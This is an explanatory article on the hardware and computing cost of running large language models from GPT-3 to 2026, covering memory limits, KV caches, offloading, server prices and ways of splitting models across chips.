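# The Computing Cost of Running Large Language Models, from GPT-3 to 2026

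## What a machine does when a language model writes text

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute which piece of text is likely to come next, adds one piece, and repeats. Developers first train the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts a huge body of text well. Then they run it for users, which is called inference. A developer pays for training roughly once per model but pays for inference every time someone asks a question. The cost of inference therefore largely determines who can offer a model, to how many people, and at what price.

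The usual starting point is OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175 billion internal numbers, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. No single chip of the time could hold them all. The price of a given level of ability has since fallen a long way, but the largest models of 2026 still run on groups of linked chips. Following one request through the machine is the easiest way to see where the cost comes from.

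### From prompt to reply

The software around a model first cuts the user's text into tokens, the units of text that the model takes in and produces. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates that an English token averages about four characters, or three quarters of a word. The ratio varies with the text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, converted 16.2 billion words from web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. Rare words take more tokens than common ones. Cook, in *The difference between tokens and words*, splits the sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn." into nine tokens, four of them for "flugelhorn".

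Each token then becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. In GPT-3, the list has 12,288 numbers and the stack has 96 layers. Like nearly all large language models, GPT-3 uses a design called the transformer, in which each layer has two steps. The first, attention, compares a token with the tokens before it and mixes in information from the relevant ones. The second, a feedforward block, works on each token's list separately, expanding it to four times its length and shrinking it back. Almost all the work in both steps is multiplication by large grids of numbers. These numbers are the model's parameters, or weights, which are set during training and stay fixed during inference.

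The number of parameters depends on the network's shape. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, a standard layer has 12 × n² parameters, where n is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. In GPT-3, n is 12,288, so each layer has about 1.81 billion parameters and the 96 layers have about 174 billion. Most of the few remaining parameters are in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

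After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one of the likely tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and GPT-3 uses the same tokenizer.

The machine processes the tokens of the prompt and the reply differently. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022), a study from Google, analyses the two phases separately as prefill and decode. In prefill, the whole prompt is already available, so the machine can put all its tokens through the layers in a single pass, which yields the first token of the reply. In decode, each later token needs its own pass through all the layers, because its computation depends on the token before it, which does not exist until the previous pass has finished. A reply of 100 tokens, or roughly 75 words, therefore takes about a hundred passes in sequence, whether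 the prompt is one line or ten pages. The system keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in what engineers call the KV cache, so each decode pass processes only the newest token.

*AI: It's All About Inference Now* (Gschwind, 2025) points out that the whole text is already available during training, so the model can predict all of its tokens at the same time. This makes transformers very well suited to training hardware. They are a more awkward fit when they write, because they must produce tokens one after another.

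A user may also see only part of what the model wrote. Reasoning models first produce tokens that work through the problem, and OpenAI hides these tokens but bills them as output. Each one requires a decode pass, like any other token.

### The arithmetic of one token

The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. In a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A dense model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. For GPT-3:

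2 × 175 billion parameters = 350 billion FLOP per token

The rule applies to both prompt and output tokens. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which grow with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues add a term for these, equal to 2 × number of layers × text length × list length. At 2,048 tokens, the longest text GPT-3 could handle, the term comes to about 5 billion FLOP per token, under 2% of the total. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* by Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), estimates that the comparisons take more computation than everything else once the text is more than eight times as long as the model's list length. With GPT-3's list length, that would be about 98,000 tokens.

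Training takes more arithmetic per token than inference and involves far more tokens. After each forward pass, the training software works backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes 6N FLOP per token, compared with 2N for inference. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

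In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, written for the cloud company Lambda, Li (2020) estimated that this much computation would take 355 years on a single V100, then a standard NVIDIA datacenter chip, and cost $4.6 million at the lowest rental price Li could find. Li assumed the chip would run at 28 trillion FLOP per second, a rate that well-tuned software could beat. At the same rate, the arithmetic for one token of output takes an eightieth of a second.

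GPT-3 would have to process about 900 billion tokens, three times the number it was trained on, before running it had taken as much arithmetic as training it. A popular service can process roughly that many. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, writes that cumulative inference costs have become comparable to initial training costs and in some cases exceed them. A single reply still uses little energy. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages of text with the full GPT-3 could take around 0.4 kilowatt-hours, a few cents' worth of electricity.

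### Accelerators, memory and servers

Language models run on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The main examples are NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs (graphics processors adapted for this work) and Google's TPUs. NVIDIA rates its A100, released in 2020, at 312 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At that rate, the 350 billion FLOP for a GPT-3 token would take about 1.1 milliseconds. If arithmetic were the only limit, one A100 could generate nearly 900 tokens a second, far faster than anyone reads.

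Speed also depends on how quickly numbers reach the arithmetic units. An accelerator keeps a model's parameters in memory attached to the chip. In the V100, stacks of memory sit on the same piece of silicon as the processor (Feldman, 2018, *NVIDIA Refreshes V100 GPUs, Upgrades DGX Lineup*). The memory's capacity is the number of bytes it can hold, and its bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from it. The first A100 had 40 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1,555 gigabytes per second.

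Memory bandwidth can limit a model's speed even when the model fits easily in memory. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters and takes up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. Each decode pass uses every parameter, so the chip must read all 3 gigabytes from memory to produce one token for one user. On the first A100, this takes about 1.9 milliseconds. The arithmetic, 3 billion FLOP, takes about a hundredth of a millisecond, so the arithmetic units could in principle do it about 200 times while the parameters arrive. Austin and colleagues warn that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations per second can easily achieve only a tenth of that if it spends its time moving parameters around.

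Prefill largely avoids the memory bandwidth limit, because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for every token of the prompt. *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, likewise describes prefill as loading the arithmetic units and decode as limited by memory bandwidth.

Pope and colleagues showed this difference in a real system running PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. With the earlier conversation already in the cache, the system could read 64 new tokens from a user and write a 64-token reply in 1.9 seconds on 64 TPUs. The 2N rule implies that reading 64 tokens takes about as much arithmetic as writing 64. Yet the system took 29 milliseconds to write each token, so writing took up more than nine tenths of the time. Reading parameters from memory explains only part of this, because the 64 chips also had to exchange results during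 every pass.

Chips rarely work alone, even in much smaller installations. They are usually grouped in a server, a single machine that holds several accelerators and the links between them. NVIDIA (2020) offered the A100 in servers of four or eight GPUs, with links that carry 600 gigabytes per second between GPUs. This is very fast for a connection between chips, but well under half the speed at which each A100 reads its own memory.

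### Latency, throughput and cost per token

Latency and throughput are two measures of a system's speed. Latency is how long one user waits. Engineers usually split it into the time to the first token, which depends mostly on prefill, and the time between later tokens, which depends on decode. Meta's *Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) sets an ideal of under 350 milliseconds for the first token. Throughput is how many tokens per second the system produces for all its users together. Cost per token is what the operator pays for the hardware per second, divided by throughput.

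Serving each user faster can raise the cost per token, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an operator rents eight GPUs at $2 an hour each, the rate Erdil assumes for the NVIDIA H100, and they produce 1,000 tokens a second for 50 simultaneous users. Each user gets 20 tokens a second, or about 15 words. The operator pays $16 an hour for 3.6 million tokens, or about $4.40 per million. If the operator instead admits only 10 users at a time and each gets 50 tokens a second, total output drops to 500 tokens a second and the cost per million tokens doubles to almost $9.

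Real systems have the same tradeoff, because smaller groups of requests move through the chips faster but split the cost of each pass among fewer users. The right balance depends on the job. Someone chatting with a model wants quick replies, while a company running a million documents through one overnight cares mainly about the total bill. A speed or cost figure means little without the other, since a system can be fast because it serves few users at once, or cheap because its users wait longer.

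### Model sizes and chip memory, 2018 to 2022

Before GPT-3, most of these questions mattered to few people, because the best-known language models fitted on one accelerator. Model sizes then changed quickly. The table compares the sizes of some of the largest or most influential models with the memory of an NVIDIA datacenter GPU from the same period.

| Year | Model | Developer | Parameters | Memory of one NVIDIA datacenter GPU |
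|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BERT-Large | Google | 355 million | 32 GB (V100) |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion | 32 GB (V100) |
| 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion | 32 GB (V100) |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 40 GB (A100); 80 GB by November |
| 2022 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | over 500 billion | 80 GB (A100) |
| 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 80 GB (A100) |

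The sizes up to GPT-3 come from Brown and colleagues. Counts differ slightly between sources. For example, NVIDIA (2021) gives BERT-Large 340 million parameters. The 80-gigabyte A100 appears in an NVIDIA data sheet dated November 2020 (NVIDIA, 2020). The models also differ in design. BERT-Large analyses text but does not write it. T5 has separate halves for reading and writing, so a given token passes through only about half of its parameters, and the 2N rule therefore overstates its arithmetic.

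Models still grew much faster than the memory of the chips that ran them. From BERT-Large to PaLM, the parameter count grew about 1,500-fold in four years, while the memory of NVIDIA's datacenter GPU grew two and a half times. Li noticed the mismatch as early as 2020, when the largest models were growing at least tenfold a year and NVIDIA's flagship server chip had gone from 32 to 40 gigabytes in two years. Li concluded that researchers would have to split such models across several chips. A single A100 could do more than enough arithmetic to serve one user of GPT-3, but it didn't have enough memory to hold the model.

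## Why early models did not fit in one chip's memory

Brown and colleagues write that GPT-3 was often too large to fit on the test servers of benchmarks that kept their test questions private, so they reported results on the development questions instead. The model's weights and the KV cache take up most of an accelerator's memory during inference.

### Memory for the weights

The formula for the weights is simple:

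weight memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

With 16-bit numbers, a common choice for inference at the time, each parameter takes two bytes. For GPT-3:

175 billion × 2 bytes = 350 GB

Published sizes for the same model vary. Li assumed four bytes per parameter and got 700 GB. *FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives 325 GB for a model of the same shape. Its formula yields 348 billion bytes, so it evidently uses gigabytes of 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a billion. The sizes below use two bytes per parameter and gigabytes of a billion bytes.

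| Chip | Year | Memory | Chips needed to hold 350 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100, larger version | 2018 | 32 GB | 11 |
| A100, first version | May 2020 | 40 GB | 9 |
| A100, larger version | November 2020 | 80 GB | 5 |

A standard server held eight of the first A100 chips, one too few for GPT-3. NVIDIA's *Training, Inference, Data Analytics Unified on One Platform* (2020) announced such a server, the DGX A100, on 14 May 2020, the same month that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Its eight A100s had 320 GB of memory in total, 30 GB less than the model needed. NVIDIA's older DGX-2 could hold the model because it had sixteen V100s with 32 GB each, or 512 GB in total.

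These chip counts are minimums, because a chip also needs room for its inputs and intermediate results. *ZeRO-Inference*, from Microsoft's DeepSpeed project, points out that a model with 16 billion parameters will not run on a 32 GB V100, because its weights alone take up all 32 GB. In July 2022, Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* announced BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, almost as many as GPT-3. Its weights would fit on 11 V100s, but the V100 setup in Hugging Face's *Incredibly Fast BLOOM Inference with DeepSpeed and Accelerate* has 24. The weights of Megatron-Turing NLG, which has 530 billion parameters, would fit on 27 A100s of 40 GB each, but DeepSpeed puts the real requirement at 40 or more, which is five full servers.

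### Memory for each conversation

The KV cache takes its name from keys and values, two lists of numbers that each attention layer computes for every token. To process a new token, the layer compares it with the keys of all the earlier tokens. The more closely a key matches, the more of that token's value the layer mixes in. An earlier token's key and value do not change as the text gets longer, so the system can compute them once and keep them in the cache.

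In standard attention, the key and the value are each as long as the list of numbers that represents the token, a length known as the model's width. The cache therefore grows by a fixed amount with every token:

cache per token = 2 × number of layers × model width × bytes per number

For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288:

2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes = 4.7 MB

Each token stands for about four characters of text, but its keys and values take up 4.7 million bytes of memory for as long as the conversation lasts. A full-length conversation of 2,048 tokens takes 9.7 GB, more than three times the size of GPT-2's weights. This is an upper bound, because Brown and colleagues used a restricted form of attention in alternate layers, where each token attends only to others within a limited band. Software that discarded the unused keys and values could save some of the space.

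All users share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache, so the memory left after loading the weights limits how many conversations a system can serve at once. If nothing else took up memory, nine 40 GB A100s would have 10 GB to spare, enough for one full-length GPT-3 conversation. Five 80 GB A100s would have room for five such conversations, and eight would have room for about 30.

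When a model serves many users at once, the cache can take up more memory than the weights. Sheng and colleagues give the example of OPT-175B, an open-weight model from Meta with the same number of layers and the same width as GPT-3. For 512 simultaneous requests, each with a 512-token prompt and a 32-token reply, the cache takes 1.2 TB, 3.8 times as much as the weights.

Pope and colleagues give a similar figure for a model with more than 500 billion parameters. With standard attention and 512 conversations of 2,048 tokens each, the cache reaches 3 TB, three times the size of the weights. That is 2.9 MB per token, less than for GPT-3, although the model is about three times as large. The standard formula can't apply unchanged here, because it assumes that keys and values are as long as the model's width, and designers can make them shorter. *DeepSpeed Inference* (2022), a paper on the Microsoft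 software, lists Megatron-Turing NLG as having 530 billion parameters, 105 layers and a width of about 20,000. By the standard formula, that model would need roughly 9 TB for the same 512 conversations, about three times as much. PaLM used a type of attention with a much smaller cache, one of several later ways to save memory.

### Keeping the weights outside the accelerator

People without enough accelerators could still run such models by offloading, which means keeping the weights in cheaper storage. This could be the ordinary memory attached to a server's main processor, or the server's solid-state disks. The DGX A100 had 1 TB of ordinary memory and 15 TB of disk, according to NVIDIA, so either could have held the weights of GPT-3.

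ZeRO-Inference keeps all the weights in ordinary memory or on disk. It copies one layer to the accelerator, runs it, frees the space and moves on to the next layer. It can also fetch the next layer while the current one is running. According to DeepSpeed, the method cuts the accelerator memory needed for Megatron-Turing NLG from 1 TB to 10 GB. With 30 TB of disk, a single V100 could in principle run a model with 15 trillion parameters.

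The price is time, because every pass through the model has to move all the weights over the link to the accelerator:

minimum time per pass = weight memory ÷ link speed

The usual link is PCIe, the standard connection between a computer and its add-on cards. *Petals* (2022), which presents a system for running large models on many people's computers together, puts the fourth generation of PCIe at 256 gigabits per second, or 32 GB per second. At that speed, moving 350 GB takes 11 seconds. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (2023) gives the same 11 seconds as the best case for generating one token from OPT-175B on one GPU, and reports that real systems were significantly slower. An A100 reads its own memory nearly fifty times as fast as PCIe delivers data. Disks can be even slower than PCIe. The one Sheng and colleagues rented read about 2 GB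 per second, so each pass would take almost three minutes.

Measured speeds roughly match these limits. Hugging Face timed BLOOM on eight A100s and relayed users' reports of running it on two. In the forum thread *Prerequisite to run bloom locally*, a user described running BLOOM on a desktop computer with 16 GB of ordinary memory and no GPU. Sheng and colleagues compared ZeRO-Inference with FlexGen, their own offloading software, by running OPT-175B on a T4, a small datacenter GPU with 16 GB of memory, in a machine with 208 GB of ordinary memory.

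| Model and hardware | Where the weights were | Requests at once | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, eight 80 GB A100s | Accelerators | 1 | 0.044 seconds per token |
| BLOOM, two A100s | Accelerators and slower memory | Not given | 15 seconds per token |
| BLOOM, desktop without a GPU | Disk | 1 | 3 minutes per token |
| OPT-175B, one T4, ZeRO-Inference | Disk | 1 | 32 tokens in 84 minutes |
| OPT-175B, one T4, FlexGen | Ordinary memory and disk | 256 | 8,192 tokens in 3.3 hours |
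| OPT-175B, one T4, FlexGen with 4-bit numbers | Ordinary memory | 144 | 4,608 tokens in 68 minutes |

The fourth row comes to 157 seconds per token, close to the 175 seconds expected from a disk that reads 2 GB per second. The gap between the first two rows depends partly on the software. Hugging Face compares the 15 seconds with 10 milliseconds on eight A100s, but 10 milliseconds matches its average for 32 requests at once. For a single request, the same program took 230 milliseconds on eight A100s, and a faster program took the 44 milliseconds in the table. Offloading was therefore about 65 times slower than the same program on eight A100s and about 340 times slower than the faster program.

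A better processor helps little when the weights are on disk. The desktop user estimated that BLOOM would still need 31.5 seconds per token if all the weights were in ordinary memory, so most of the three minutes went to reading the disk. Adding a powerful gaming GPU would not speed things up much, according to a reply to byeai in *Locally run instance in an RTX 3090*, because the disk would still be the bottleneck.

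These speeds are too slow for conversation. A 75-word reply takes 18 minutes at the theoretical best of 11 seconds per token, and five hours on the desktop computer.

### Why offloading suited overnight jobs

Offloading works much better when there are many requests and nobody is waiting, because loading the weights takes the same time however many requests use them. FlexGen therefore loads a layer, runs a large group of requests through it, and only then loads the next layer. With 4-bit numbers, one request for 32 tokens took 612 seconds on the T4, while eight requests together took 693 seconds, only 81 seconds more.

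ZeRO-Inference follows the same logic. DeepSpeed found that keeping some of a 30-billion-parameter model's weights permanently on a V100 made it slower, because they took up space that more requests could have used. The V100 produced 43 tokens per second with all the weights in ordinary memory and 30 with all of them on disk. These totals were shared among many requests. The weights take 60 GB, so even at 32 GB per second each pass lasts almost two seconds. Each request therefore got a new token about every two seconds at best, and at least 80 requests must have run together to produce 43 tokens per second.

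Offloading suits jobs that read much more text than they generate. In the 11 seconds that GPT-3's weights take to cross the link, an A100 at its rated speed could do the arithmetic for almost 10,000 tokens. During prefill, five full-length prompts supply that many. During decode, each request supplies only one token per pass, so the system would need almost 10,000 requests at once, and at full length their caches would fill more than 90 TB. When Sheng and colleagues ran OPT-175B with FlexGen, GPU utilization was 82% during prefill and 13% during decode. In the same measurements, reading the cache during decode took more than twice as long as reading the weights, because FlexGen had also moved the cache to slower storage.

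In the best result from *DeepSpeed Inference*, one workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory reached 84 trillion FLOP per second, a little over half its theoretical maximum. The test used very large groups of requests and generated only one token per request, so nearly all the work was reading prompts.

Such jobs are common in research and business. Sheng and colleagues used FlexGen to test a 30-billion-parameter model on seven parts of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. The single T4 processed about 9,500 prompts in 21 hours. With OPT-175B and 512-token prompts, FlexGen's best speed of 1.12 tokens per second would yield about 32,000 tokens in eight hours, or a thousand replies of about 24 words each. Shorter prompts left more time for generating text, and the same T4 reached 4.26 tokens per second when prompts and replies were 128 tokens each.

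A later experiment supports the view that the link was the main obstacle. Lambda's *Benchmarking ZeRO-Inference on the NVIDIA GH200 Grace Hopper Superchip* tested offloading on a newer NVIDIA product whose processor and GPU exchange 900 GB per second, counting both directions. BLOOM ran 9 to 11 times as fast as on an A100. The GH200 also has a faster GPU than the A100, but it was still four to five times as fast as the H100, a GPU of the same generation.

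*Petals* gets around the slow link in another way, by leaving each part of the model in place and sending only the intermediate results from one computer to the next. For a model as wide as GPT-3, those results are about 25 kilobytes per token at 16 bits, compared with 350 GB of weights. For a single request, *Petals* was about ten times as fast as the best possible offloading, even over a network. Datacenters also divide models this way, but with far faster connections.

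### The price of a suitable server

Running a model of this size at normal conversational speed required enough accelerators to hold all of it. The DGX A100 server cost $199,000 at its launch in 2020, according to DatacenterDynamics. GPT-3 at 16 bits would have needed two, costing about $400,000 before networking, power and staff.

Renting GPUs avoided the large upfront payment. In 2020 Li quoted $12 an hour for eight V100s. At that rate, sixteen V100s with 32 GB each, enough for GPT-3's weights, would have cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 for a year of continuous use.

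After BLOOM's release in 2022, anyone could download a model of GPT-3's size, so more people faced the same question. In *Hosting bloom 176B model for inference*, a discussion that NonStatic opened on Hugging Face's site, one participant priced a year of Amazon's largest server in a cheaper range at $112,000, then noticed that it had only 192 GB of GPU memory, about half of what BLOOM needed. Another participant listed two larger Amazon servers. One cost $32 an hour and had 320 GB, enough for most of the model, while the other cost $41 an hour, or about $360,000 a year, and had 640 GB, enough for all of it.

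The same participant had found a server without GPUs for $5 an hour. It had enough ordinary memory for BLOOM, but loading the model once took 61 minutes, and generating a few short texts could take several minutes. The participant thought the server was adequate for offline work, and considered continuous hosting on GPUs too expensive for most people unless they could pass the cost on to customers.

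A single user could not generate nearly enough tokens to justify the cost of the better machine. Hugging Face measured 44 milliseconds per token on eight 80 GB A100s, which would give one person about 82,000 tokens an hour. At $41 an hour for the server, that is about $500 per million tokens.

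## Splitting one model across many chips

Hugging Face timed two programs running BLOOM on eight A100s, one at 230 milliseconds per token and the other at 44. The programs differed partly in how well their code was tuned and partly in how they divided the model among the chips. The slower one gave each chip several complete layers, a method called pipeline parallelism. The faster one gave each chip a slice of every layer, a method called tensor parallelism. Both methods make a large model fit, but only tensor parallelism shortens the wait for a single user.

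### Whole layers on each chip

GPT-3 can be split across sixteen of the first A100s, or two full servers. Under pipeline parallelism, each chip holds the weights for six of the 96 layers, about 22 GB, and the KV cache for those layers. A new token starts on chip 1, which runs it through layers 1 to 6 and sends the result to chip 2. The result is only about 25 kilobytes, so a modest network can carry it. When chip 16 has finished, the software picks the next token and chip 1 can start again.

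Each chip needs about 14 milliseconds to read its 22 GB of weights. The 16 chips run one after another, so a token takes 16 × 14, or about 225 milliseconds. A single hypothetical A100 with enough memory for all of GPT-3 would take just as long. As *DeepSpeed Inference* explains, a pipeline combines the chips' memory capacity but not their memory bandwidth.

With one user, fifteen of the sixteen chips are idle at any moment. An operator can keep them busy by sending in more requests, so that each chip works on a different group. Users wait as long as before, but the system produces far more tokens in total. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* shows this effect in a test on ten networked gaming GPUs. One user got 1.65 tokens per second from BLOOM, while ten simultaneous users got 1.17 each, about seven times as many in total.

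The best number of groups depends on the phase. In decode, each chip has to read its weights again for every group, so it is best to use only enough groups to keep all the chips busy. In prefill, arithmetic limits the speed, and using more, smaller groups reduces idle time while the pipeline fills and empties. Microsoft's DeepSpeed software therefore uses more groups for prefill than for decode. On a model of GPT-3's size, it processed prompts 1.18 times as fast as a pipeline in FasterTransformer, NVIDIA's own inference software.

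### A slice of every layer on each chip

In *Megatron-LM*, Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) developed a simple way to split a transformer layer across GPUs. They wanted to train models too big for one GPU, but the method also works for inference.

The feedforward block has two grids of weights. In GPT-3, the first turns a list of 12,288 numbers into 49,152 intermediate numbers, and the second turns those back into 12,288. With sixteen chips, each chip holds the part of the first grid that produces 3,072 of the intermediate numbers, and the part of the second grid that uses the same 3,072. Each chip can therefore do its share of both steps without exchanging data with the others in between. It produces a list of 12,288 partial sums, and the chips must then add their sixteen lists together to get the block's output.

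The direction of the first cut matters because a nonlinear function is applied between the two grids. Applying it to a total gives a different answer from applying it to the parts and then adding, so chips that had only partial sums would have to stop and combine them first. Attention is easier to divide because it already consists of separate units called heads. GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, so each chip takes six, together with their share of the KV cache.

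An all-reduce adds up the partial results and gives every chip the total. Each layer needs two, one after attention and one after the feedforward block, and no chip can continue until it has the total. GPT-3 therefore needs 192 all-reduces per token. Erdil uses a timing formula from the code of NVIDIA's communication library, which gives about 25 microseconds for one all-reduce among sixteen GPUs in two servers, or almost 5 milliseconds for all 192. The chips read their weights in parallel with one another, which takes 14 milliseconds, so a token would take about 19 milliseconds instead of 225.

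Real software is slower than this, but tensor parallelism is still the standard way to speed up a reply. *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on faster all-reduces, describes the same two all-reduces per layer and rates other ways of splitting a model as less effective at reducing the time per token. *flash-comm* (2026) profiles a typical workload in which all-reduces took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds in each decode step, or 11%.

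### Combining the two

Links inside a server are much faster than links between servers, so engineers often use tensor parallelism within each server and pipeline parallelism between servers. Pope and colleagues reprint FasterTransformer's results for Megatron-Turing NLG, the 530-billion-parameter model, on 80 GB A100s. Each request had a 128-token prompt and an 8-token reply.

| Arrangement | GPUs | Time for one request | Highest share of peak arithmetic, any batch size |
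|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, 16 slices | 16 | 585 ms | 46% |
| Tensor, 32 slices | 32 | 451 ms | 33% |
| Pipeline of 3 stages, 8 slices each | 24 | 866 ms | 51% |

The pipeline used 50% more GPUs than the 16-slice arrangement but took 48% longer to answer one request. With 256 requests at once, however, it made the best use of its chips. Doubling the number of slices from 16 to 32 cut the time for one request by less than a quarter.

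*DeepSpeed Inference* used the same kind of hybrid for large jobs. On two servers, it ran a model of GPT-3's size with 1.5 times the throughput of FasterTransformer's best arrangement. It scheduled work better and moved the caches of waiting requests into ordinary memory, which left room for more requests on the GPUs. The gain was about the same for a 530-billion-parameter model on five servers, but that comparison was with FasterTransformer using tensor parallelism alone, because its hybrid crashed.

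Erdil doubts that pipelines are worth using for inference on NVIDIA hardware. If a model fits on half the chips, the operator can run two copies that never have to communicate. A pipeline leaves more room for caches, but a fast service can't use that room. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read all 80 GB of its memory, so at more than about 41 tokens per second per user, it can't read its full memory for each token.

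*Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) reaches a different conclusion, based on simulations of Llama models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. In these simulations, pipelines had higher throughput than independent copies of the model when batches were large, mainly because they had more room for caches. This is compatible with Erdil's argument, which covers fast services, because large batches make each user's tokens arrive more slowly.

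The same tradeoffs appear on desktop machines. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compares one DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer, with two linked together. Across 13 models, tensor parallelism cut the median time between tokens to 58% of the single-machine time, not far from the ideal of 50%. Pipeline parallelism didn't shorten it. But with 64 simultaneous requests, two independent copies of the model would have had higher throughput than tensor parallelism for 11 of the 13 models.

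### PaLM on 64 chips

Pope and colleagues used tensor parallelism to run PaLM on 64 TPU v4 chips, hardware built for this kind of splitting. Each chip has about 34 GB of memory and fast links to its neighbours in a three-dimensional grid. PaLM had 48 attention heads, which don't divide evenly among 64 chips, so they padded it to 64 heads. This added 18 billion parameters, but the efficiency gained from dividing the model more evenly outweighed the extra computation.

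They tuned the system separately for quick replies and for bulk work:

| Job | Requests at once | Bits per weight | Time | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick: read 2,048 tokens | 1 | 8 | 0.29 s | 43% |
| Quick: write 64 tokens each | 64 | 8 | 1.82 s | 14% |
| Bulk: read 2,048 tokens each | 512 | 16 | 85.2 s | 76% |
| Bulk: write 64 tokens each | 512 | 16 | 6.0 s | 33% |

In the second row, each of 64 users waited 29 milliseconds per token. The time in that row makes up most of the 1.9-second chatbot turn, which used 1,920 cached tokens of earlier conversation. In bulk mode, each user waited about 94 milliseconds per token, but the system generated a total of about 5,500 tokens per second, compared with 2,200 in quick mode.

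Reading the weights accounts for only about a quarter of the 29 milliseconds. At 8 bits, the weights take up 540 GB. Split across 64 chips that each read 1,200 GB per second, they take 7 milliseconds to read. Reading 16-bit weights should take 7 milliseconds longer, and the measured time did rise by about 8, to 36.9. Most of the remaining time must have gone on exchanging results between chips, reading caches and other overheads.

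PaLM runs each layer's attention and feedforward blocks in parallel on the same input, so each layer needs one all-reduce between chips instead of two. When Pope and colleagues tested a version that ran the blocks one after the other, as is usual, each decode step took 14% longer. They also had the chips keep computing while results were being transferred, one of several low-level improvements that together made the system about 1.4 times as fast.

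### Cutting the grids in two directions

The method from *Megatron-LM* cuts each grid of weights in one direction only. Each chip then takes in the full list for every token and produces a full-length list of partial sums. A chip with a thinner slice has less to read and less to calculate, but its lists are as long as before. If V is the amount of data in one set of full-length lists, the communication time for a feedforward block is about:

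one-dimensional split: 2V ÷ link speed

The number of chips doesn't appear in the formula. Adding chips shortens everything except communication, which takes up a growing share of the total.

Pope and colleagues therefore cut the grids in both directions. On 64 chips, each chip held a square block of PaLM's feedforward weights that took in 4,608 of the 18,432 numbers in a token's list and contributed to 4,608 of the 73,728 intermediate numbers. Each chip could thus exchange only part of each list, and only with the chips in its row or column of blocks. This layout added a round of communication between the multiplications by the two grids.

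Suppose the chips divide the token's list into X parts and the intermediate list, which is four times as long, into Y parts. The time is then 2V × (1/X + 4/Y) ÷ link speed, where X × Y is the number of chips, n. It is shortest when X is half the square root of n and Y is twice the square root:

two-dimensional split: 8V ÷ (√n × link speed)

The one-dimensional and two-dimensional splits take the same time on 16 chips. The two-dimensional split takes half as long as the one-dimensional split on 64 chips and a quarter as long on 256.

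For bulk prefill, the system instead left the lists in place and sent the weights from chip to chip. With a million tokens in a batch, the lists take up far more space than a layer's weights, so this moved less data. The system reached 76% of peak arithmetic speed this way.

### Why more chips eventually slow a reply down

The square-root formula suggests that more chips always help. It counts only the amount of data, however, and even a tiny message takes time to arrive. In decode, messages are small enough for this delay to matter more than link speed. Erdil adds it to the calculation:

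time per token = 2d × (√n − 1) + r ÷ n

Here r is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, so r ÷ n is the reading time when n chips share the work. The rest of the time is network delay. With a two-dimensional split, about √n chips take part in each exchange. If they pass messages around a ring, they need √n − 1 hops to add up the results and √n − 1 more to distribute the total. The delay factor d is the number of layers × exchanges per layer × time per hop.

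Going from n chips to n + 1 saves about r ÷ n² of reading time and adds about d ÷ √n of network delay. The saving shrinks faster than the added delay, so at some point the two are equal:

best number of chips = (r ÷ d)^(2/3)

For GPT-3 on H100s, Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer and one microsecond per hop, so d is 96 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.384 milliseconds. An H100 reads about 3,300 GB per second, which makes r about 106 milliseconds. The best number is 42 chips, giving 148 tokens per second. The same formula gives the speeds for other numbers of chips:

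| H100s | Reading weights | Network delay | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13.3 ms | 1.4 ms | 68 |
| 16 | 6.6 ms | 2.3 ms | 112 |
| 42 | 2.5 ms | 4.2 ms | 148 |
| 100 | 1.1 ms | 6.9 ms | 125 |
| 400 | 0.3 ms | 14.6 ms | 67 |

By this estimate, 400 chips would serve one user no faster than eight. An operator with unlimited money would still stop at about 42.

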